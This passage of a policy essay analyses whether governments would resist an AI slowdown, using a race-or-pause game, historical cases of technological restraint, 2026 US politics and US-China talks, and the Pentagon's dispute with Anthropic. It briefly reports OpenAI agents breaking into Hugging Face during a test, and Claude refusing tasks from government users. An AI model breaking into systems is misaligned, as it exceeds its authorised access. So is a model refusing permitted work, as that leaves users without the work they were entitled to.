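- Ordinary worries about jobs, children's safety, fraud or privacy could grow into a coalition that gets burdensome rules passed. The government need not believe in superintelligence at all.
- Leaders could become frightened of AI itself, perhaps after an accident or a convincing demonstration.
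- National security officials could conclude that superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own, threatens the country.

Katzke and Futerman hope for the security route. The forum writer considers it fragile because it fails if officials believe that China has hidden data centres or that their own are safe from attack. He thinks the worst case is a government that understands enough about AI to want to win a race but not enough to fear winning it. If he is right, a moderately capable state could be more hostile to a slowdown than either a very capable or an oblivious one.

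### A two-state game

Whether a capable state would resist a slowdown depends heavily on how dangerous racing is, as a simple game with illustrative numbers shows. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, either could win, so each gets 5 on average. But if either state races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with −20 instead.

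A state that races alone at d = 0.05 can therefore expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | d = 0.05 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, one pauses | 8.5 for the racer, −1 for the other | 1 for the racer, −6 for the other |
| Both race | 3.75 each | −2.5 each |

At d = 0.05, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8.5 instead of 6 if the rival pauses, and 3.75 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 3.75 each, although both would prefer the 6 from a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and roughly what people who expect states to resist a slowdown have in mind.

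At d = 0.3, a state that breaks a mutual pause gets 1 instead of 6, so neither state has a reason to break it. But if the rival races, a state gets −6 by pausing and −2.5 by racing. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing then has an expected value of 6p − 6(1 − p), and racing has an expected value of p − 2.5(1 − p). Pausing is the better choice only if p is at least about 41%.

The switch comes where racing alone is worth as much as a mutual pause, which is when 10(1 − d) − 20d = 6, or d ≈ 0.13. That is more than 40,000 times the risk Compton was willing to take. Just above the switch, a pause is stable in principle but needs a lot of trust. At d = 0.15, a state has to be 89% sure that its rival will pause, compared with 67% at d = 0.2 and 19% at d = 0.5.

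When the switch comes depends on what states think they could win or lose. If a disaster left them with −100, the switch would come at under 4%. If the disaster stayed at −20 but a lone winner got 20 instead of 10, it would come at 35%. Officials who expect total dominance from superintelligence will therefore accept much more danger than officials who expect several years of economic growth.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that is far more favourable to a pause. In it, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so a state should hold back if it is 11% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman also claim that any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would make both states prefer not to build superintelligence. That claim is too strong, because a 5% chance of disaster (d = 0.05) is not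 negligible and racing still dominates at that level.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed game, in which one state may be ahead and nobody is certain that superintelligence is possible. It finds four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race, as at d = 0.05 above. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, as at d = 0.3. In Subversion, the leading state pauses out of fear, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, the danger is so great that both pause even without trust.

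Safe Harmony is nearly impossible in the simple game because a second racer adds no danger once the first has started. If each racer instead adds its own separate chance d of disaster, then once d exceeds 0.2, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game's outcome therefore depends heavily on whether two projects are more dangerous than one.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings less of an advantage and when states are unsure they could win. It is hardest to sustain when the two states are level. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

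### How capacity changes the game

To play this game well, a state has to estimate d. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but they use 15% for a wider class of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of control. The 13% switch point lies between these figures, so two governments could read the same research and adopt opposite policies because one counted only extinction and the other counted the wider class.

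One state's bad estimate can also prevent a pause. Suppose d is really 0.3 but one state believes it is 0.05. That state races whatever its rival does. Its better-informed rival can predict this and should race too, since −2.5 is better than −6.

A state also has to verify what its rival is doing. Suppose d is 0.3 and American officials think China is only 30% likely to be pausing, so they plan to race. They then get an inspection system that would catch a secret project 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that China is pausing rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 59%, and pausing becomes the better choice. Even poor inspections could be enough, as Katzke and Futerman argue. But 59% is well short of the 89% a state would need at d = 0.15, so verification has to be most reliable when the danger looks moderate.

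Katzke and Futerman give another reason inspections are difficult, drawn from research on why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. This is hardest when a technology has spread throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect controls on AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and would need huge, easily visible data centres.

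A treaty that restricts only work on superintelligence has become harder to verify, because the companies trying to build it also sell AI to offices and armies. Satellites can still see the data centres, but an inspector looking at a building cannot tell which product the chips inside are working on. A treaty could still limit the total number of chips or the size of training runs, but that would restrict a lot of ordinary business, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

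Finally, a state has to make its own agencies comply. Suppose China is 60% likely to want a pause and, if it does, 60% likely to make every ministry, military unit and company obey. The chance that China pauses is then 36%, below the required 41%, so the United States should race even though China would probably prefer a pause. Chinese officials have the same problem with the United States, though Americans who worry about Chinese cheating rarely mention it. A US president can promise restraint but cannot guarantee that the next president, or a classified programme, will keep the promise.

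State capacity can make a slowdown easier or harder to agree on, depending on the kind of capacity. A state is a better partner for a pause if it estimates risks well, inspects well and controls its own agencies, but a worse one if it is very good at secrecy, because others can't trust its word.

### Technologies that states gave up

The premise also implies that states do not give up technologies with great strategic promise. A survey written for a legal forum collects many cases in which they have done so. It counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb.

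Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material ("death dust") to make an area deadly, are one of the survey's more useful examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into them. An attempt to ban them by treaty failed, but all three countries abandoned them anyway. This counts against the claim that states never restrain themselves without an enforceable treaty, although the countries may have abandoned the weapons simply because they were not very good.

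In another case, the American military research agency DARPA gave up an ambitious AI programme when the results looked too distant. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". In the early 1990s DARPA ended it and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Fear of thinking machines was not the reason, but a military could make the same choice again if progress stalled.

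The survey identifies a selection problem that makes restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but a weapon that nobody built gets little attention or leaves no public record. People also tend to explain restraint away afterwards by saying that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

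This is a fair point, but selection can also bias the evidence the other way. Someone who looks for abandoned technologies will find them, and a list of successes at restraint doesn't show how often states restrain themselves. Many entries on the list also weren't decisions to hold back. For example, infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles. These failures of capacity suggest that an incompetent state may slow a technology down without meaning to.

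According to the survey, restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge. Restraining frontier AI may be harder, because it already makes money and several companies and at least two countries are working on it. Strong public dislike also helped in the past, and it looks much more plausible for AI now than it did a few years ago.

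### What Washington resisted in 2026

President Trump has opposed slowing AI. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he said at a September event with technology executives, as quoted in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. Supporting the stock market is a very different motive from the military one in the premise.

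His administration also acted against rules that might slow the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

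In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by a Republican legislator. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. The bill would not have limited how fast anyone trained a model, so the White House seems to have opposed state regulation itself, not only slowdowns.

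The administration was much less consistent about the race with China. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

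A government that regarded AI as a race for national survival would be unlikely to sell its rival the most important input, although an official could defend these chip approvals as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Commercial interests explain both the approvals and the opposition to state laws, while military strategy explains only the opposition to state laws.

The companies' positions further complicate the argument about competent states, in which campaigners push against a government and its AI developers together. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Some developers were asking for help to go more slowly, and the White House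 responded with a voluntary accord.

The executives may have wanted less oversight than they seemed to. A limit that binds every company protects each one from competitors, and AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the executives would accept.

### Talks with China

The administration opened one channel that a slowdown would need. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct line for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

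Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would try to prevent misunderstandings and warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi, Bessent said the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen but warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

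Neither government has announced limits on AI development or any inspections. The dialogue could still help both states estimate d in the game, because an honest report of a serious accident would be very informative. But it shows almost nothing about whether either side is pausing. Leaders who want to win a race also have good reasons to set up a hotline, so the talks are weak evidence of any interest in slowing down.

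They do count against the most pessimistic version of the premise, in which rivalry rules out all cooperation on AI. Testing methods are a sensible place to start because each side can share much about how it looks for dangerous behaviour without revealing how it builds its models. If the two governments later agreed on what counts as a dangerous result, they would have part of what a treaty needs.

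### The new Congress and the veto

Most Americans favour caution on AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI slowed down, cites a similar figure of 67%, and says just 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

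These polls do not show that most Americans want a pause. People can think something is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, and answering a poll does not require them to give up anything. Roussel and colleagues cite a more demanding question, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though even that leaves open who decides when it is safe.

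Congress did little about any of this through most of 2026. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. When AI executives came to the White House two weeks later, Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

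In November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin gives AI less weight, ranking it as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the result.

The majorities are large but not large enough to overrule the president:

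| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 31 |

It is easy to imagine four Republican senators joining Democrats on AI, because Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action, but much harder to imagine eleven. Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress* reports that Trump promised on election night to veto any legislation the Democrats passed, and posted a picture of a red "VETO" hat.

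Wiblin describes several ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures with overwhelming support in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. It could attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate could block nominees, and both chambers could make company staff answer questions under oath. Most of these would help the government notice dangers without slowing anyone down. The chip restrictions that leaders of both parties want in this year's defence bill are meant to slow China.

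Wiblin doesn't think this will be enough. He wants a slowdown while AI systems are around human level, so that companies have time to test them, and he sees no supermajority for rules that strong. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence permanently. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier development. Some Republicans have also proposed slowing AI, according to AP.

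Congress also has not settled how to handle AI legislation. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees, and lawmakers have not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws. These are ordinary legislative disputes, and they would remain even if the president favoured a slowdown. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties could help a little. It plans to write AI bills and respond quickly when systems malfunction.

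### Capacity or preference?

The White House, the incoming congressional majority and several AI companies wanted different things in 2026, but all dealt with the same American state. Its agencies and their expertise did not change when the Democrats won the election. Different preferences can therefore explain why the president resists a slowdown and Senator Sanders demands one, but differences in state capacity cannot.

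The Fable 5 shutdown in June also showed that the government could hold back a leading AI company when it wanted to. An inability to impose broader limits therefore doesn't easily explain why Trump resists them. He may still be right that a unilateral slowdown would help China, but that is a strategic judgment that other capable people in Washington dispute.

If resistance comes mainly from preference, it could end quickly. Sanders thinks Trump is persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day." Wiblin expects a change to take another shock at least as big as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The forum writer warns that such shocks help only if people blame the AI, because if they blame China or terrorists, the obvious response is to build a more powerful AI for defence.

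Low state capacity would become the main obstacle once a president did want a slowdown. The government would have to count the chips, inspect the data centres, judge whether new models were too dangerous and convince China that no American agency was cheating. Even if a president changed his mind about AI quickly, building an inspection service that China would trust would take years.

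## What it costs to oppose a state's research priorities

The argument's fifth premise is that opposing governments and militaries harms those who do it. Some version of this is obviously true, since governments hand out contracts, security clearances and invitations, and can take them back. But the premise supports staying silent about a slowdown only if the harm is large compared with what a campaign for one might achieve.

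### A 10% chance of destruction

To show how a security service might turn on its critics, trevor uses the example of gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Suppose relations with China or Russia worsen and American security officials decide that the research is vital. An agency's leaders, a corrupt clique or one official with the authority to run operations might then conclude that the quickest way to protect the research is to target its most effective opponents. They could be quite wrong, but the plan only has to look good enough for someone to approve it or to please a boss.

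He then calculates that a 10% chance of a community ceasing to exist lowers the expected value of everything it will produce by about 10%. He thinks people who work on AI safety closely resemble the groups that intelligence agencies have infiltrated in the past. He told one reader that even a 3% chance of effective altruism being destroyed would be worth looking into.

The multiplication is correct, but it can't tell a community whether to campaign. That depends on how much risk the campaign adds, and on what the campaign might gain. Let V be the value of everything else the community will do if it survives, b its chance of destruction if it keeps quiet, and r the extra chance that a campaign adds. Let G be the campaign's expected gain and C the expected cost of smaller harms, such as a lost contract. Keeping quiet is worth (1 − b)V, and campaigning is worth (1 − b − r)V + G − C. Campaigning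 is therefore better if

G > rV + C

The background risk b drops out because the community runs it either way.

If V = 100, b = 6% and r = 2 percentage points, campaigning raises the total risk from 6% to 8%, an expected loss of 2. Smaller harms add a loss of 1. The campaign has a 5% chance of winning a policy worth 100, so G = 5. The community therefore loses 3 and gains 5 by campaigning, a net gain of 2. Someone who multiplied V by the full 8% and left out G would have counted a loss of 8.

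These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of r. If the campaign had only a 2% chance of success, it would lose 1 instead of gaining 2. So trevor could be right about a particular campaign, but he would have to argue that it was unlikely to work or that it added a lot of danger, and he does neither.

V also depends on how bad the situation is. One commenter replied to trevor that what powerful people can accept doesn't change the risks from AI. If only a global ban could prevent a disaster, the community's other work would be worth little without one, so the community would have less to lose by speaking out.

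The formula obscures one consideration in trevor's favour. The people who launch a campaign are usually a small part of the community, but a hostile official may not distinguish them from everyone else. A researcher who never signed a petition could lose a grant because a colleague did. Campaigners who count only the risk to themselves will therefore take too much risk.

### Fear that costs the state nothing

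The commenter who suggested that trevor's theory could be propaganda gave the second reply, which was that fear alone can silence a state's critics. In the example above, a community that believed r was 6 points instead of 2 would expect to lose 6 + 1 = 7 points by campaigning, so it would give up a worthwhile campaign even if no official knew the community existed.

When a reader told trevor that his post smelled of anxiety, he agreed and said that the more people are exposed to intelligence agencies, the more they realise it makes sense to be scared. He may be reporting his experience accurately, but fear is a poor way to estimate r, particularly for someone who also thinks these agencies spread disinformation about their own abilities.

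Self-censorship is also hard to measure, because nobody records the testimony that experts decide not to give. The penalties that governments impose openly are easier to study, and include lost access to officials and secrets, lost contracts, legal action, surveillance and damage to reputation.

### Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided to go ahead three months later.

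Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disliked him and had wanted the hydrogen bomb. A former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the commission suspended his clearance and drew up charges. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The FBI tapped his telephones, including calls with his lawyers, and passed what it heard to Strauss. After a hearing of about four weeks, a board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

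This is close to what trevor fears, because one determined official used the state's powers against a man who had opposed a military research programme. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study, but he never again had official influence over nuclear policy. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

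But all the committee members at the 1949 meeting had opposed the crash programme, and only Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Another member, the physicist Isidor Rabi, succeeded him as chairman and went on to advise President Eisenhower. Oppenheimer's opposition gave Strauss a motive to attack him, and he was an unusually easy target because he had communist connections and had lied to security officers about an approach from a friend on behalf of the Soviets.

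### The science advisers and Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, many more scientists broke with the Pentagon. The Jasons, its secret physics advisers, chose their own members and problems. In 1966 they reported that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced the North's ability to support the war in the South, and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors instead. The government did not punish them for the finding. The pressure on those who later resigned came from antiwar protesters. Those who stayed became more secretive, and the group still exists.

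The President's Science Advisory Committee fared worse. Eisenhower had brought it into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By 1969 former presidential science advisers were testifying against President Nixon's missile defence plans. Richard Garwin, a physicist who belonged to both the committee and the Jasons, then testified against the supersonic airliner Nixon wanted, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971. After his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members, and in 1973 he abolished the committee.

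The scientists lost their access to the president, but Garwin had already won the argument about the airliner. He continued to advise the government for decades, and President Obama gave him the Medal of Freedom in 2016. The loss also hurt the White House, which had no science office of its own until Congress created one in 1976. The historian Audra Wolfe describes the distrust as mutual and says security officials started to wonder whether they would make better decisions without scientists.

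The war years also provide the best American evidence that a security service may try to destroy a movement. In its COINTELPRO programme, from 1956 to 1971, the FBI infiltrated civil rights and antiwar groups, spread false rumours and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Setting r at zero therefore looks naive. The programme ruined lives and broke up some organisations, but it did not stop the civil rights movement or the opposition to the war. It targeted people whom the FBI's director considered subversive and had little to do with research policy.

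### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with machine learning. When Google employees learned in 2018 that their company was helping, several thousand of them signed a letter asking it to stay out of "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That autumn it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

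The government did very little in response. In 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military. President Trump repeated the charge until he met Google's chief executive and said he was satisfied. By the end of 2022 Google had a share of a military cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

The employees changed Google's policy but not the Pentagon's. Other companies took over the work, and Maven became one of the military's main AI systems. This helps explain the mild response, since a government has little reason to punish a supplier it can replace. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

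### Anthropic and the Department of War

Eight years after Maven, the Pentagon treated Anthropic much more harshly. Their dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, not about how fast anyone should develop AI.

Anthropic and the U.S. government had worked together well. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

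In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

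The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk. He might instead force it to provide Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. These threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

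Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal determination followed on 3 March, when Hegseth found under a 2018 procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, that Claude posed a significant risk and that no milder measure would be enough. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. Hegseth also made a second designation under an older defence procurement law.

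### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws required it to. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, early in the case. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

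The final rulings also conflicted:

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Any person who might manipulate a product |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipping the required notice | Unlawful | An error that made no difference |
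| Result | Blocked the wider bans | Kept Claude out of Pentagon work |

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of the older law without rejecting it. The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, then conceded that it could not. Pentagon officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic, even though the government portrayed it as a potential saboteur, and had told the company that the two sides were "very close".

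Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, was more worried about Claude's training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his reasoning that if a company can enforce its contract terms by training its model, a defence system might "fail to engage". The two judges also noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users. Lin describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the military version.

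Katsas's point is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models, since nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. His point does not explain why the Pentagon needed the label when it could have bought a different model. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, writing that a contractor now had to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

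On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

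For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct loss was relatively small. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue. Anthropic warned investors that it might still suffer material losses because the government's opinion of it could influence commercial customers. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays Anthropic's claim to have lost billions of dollars of business, though no court has put a figure on the damage.

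Investors were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most ever raised in a listing. The shares sold at $83 and closed that day at $97.17. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) links his remarks to a fall in the share price to about $87. The remarks may have contributed, but the price had already fallen from $115 to $97 before he spoke.

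Michael complained in the same interview that Anthropic forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's findings include only two remaining limits, so Michael was either reading those limits very broadly or describing terms Anthropic had offered to drop.

The harm to Anthropic could have been much greater. Hegseth's original order would have made every defence contractor, including some of the world's largest technology companies, choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin lists as undisputed that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic and had chilled speech. A small charity might have closed before the first hearing, but Anthropic survived comfortably, partly because Lin blocked the broadest measure within a month and because the company could afford to fight in two courts at once.

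The government's actions against Anthropic deterred some opposition, but they also led others to support the company publicly. Within days of the lawsuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed in support. Former CIA director Leon Panetta later joined Catholic theologians in urging a rehearing, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

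Anthropic's treatment is only modest evidence that asking for an AI slowdown is safe, and it does not show what would happen to people who campaign for one. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, appealed to the industry to "pace the frontier" in September, six months after the Pentagon's ban. Trump had dinner with him later that month and signed the White House accord beside him two days after that. The government punished Anthropic over two contract terms, not over Amodei's view that AI development was moving too fast. However, asking the industry to slow itself down is gentler than campaigning for a legal limit.

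### Campaigns that changed policy

Scientists and other citizens have also opposed major weapons programmes and got some of what they wanted. In the 1950s American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. By early 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling against the tests. In St Louis, volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, and researchers who tested them found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive material that bones and teeth absorb. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

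Pauling was punished for his politics. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952, and trustees of his university pressed for his removal as head of its chemistry division. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had collected signatures for his petition. He refused, and the senators did not prosecute him. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1963. Most of the people who signed the petition or sent in teeth suffered no penalty.

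It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the treaty. President Kennedy wanted one for his own reasons, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The treaty also let them continue the research. The United States has carried out most of its nuclear tests since 1963, all of them underground. The campaign probably succeeded partly because it ended a harm the public could see without taking away what the military valued most.

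The campaign against missile defence attacked a military programme more directly. In 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned system with cheap decoys. Residents of several suburbs objected to nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In August 1969 the Senate tied on a vote to stop the system, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences to two sites each, and Congress closed the only American site soon after it opened.

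Nixon abolished the science committee, and many of its members believed he did so partly out of anger at their testimony. If they were right, the committee's loss was one consequence of their opposition. Bethe and Garwin kept their careers. It helped them a great deal that the missile defence system they opposed was expensive and would not have worked very well. Opponents of frontier AI may not have that advantage, because the technology they want to slow down does work.

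### Why some opponents paid more

The cases differ in the kinds of cost as well as their size:

| | Oppenheimer | Science committee | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lost for good | Lost until 1976 | Kept | Lost at the Pentagon, kept at the White House |
| Contracts | A consultancy about to expire | None of importance | Gave up Maven by choice | Up to $200 million, plus contractors' work |
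| Legal action | Security hearing | None | None | Two designations |
| Surveillance | Telephone taps | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Reputation | Badly damaged, later restored | Little damage | Brief criticism | Attacked by the president, but backed by investors |

Dependence on the executive branch explains much of the difference. Strauss could hurt Oppenheimer by withdrawing his clearance because most of Oppenheimer's influence came from access to secrets. Officials had no such leverage over the parents who sent in baby teeth. Anthropic got less than 1% of its revenue from the government, so officials had to threaten its other customers to cause serious harm, and Lin stopped those threats.

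Opponents also did better when they could appeal to another part of the state. Garwin could turn to Congress and Anthropic to a federal judge, while Oppenheimer faced a board that the commission itself had appointed. Most people campaigning for an AI slowdown have no clearance or government contract to lose, and from January they will have a more sympathetic Congress. Researchers who work inside government or need its permission to see unreleased models are the most exposed, and their testimony would often be the most persuasive.

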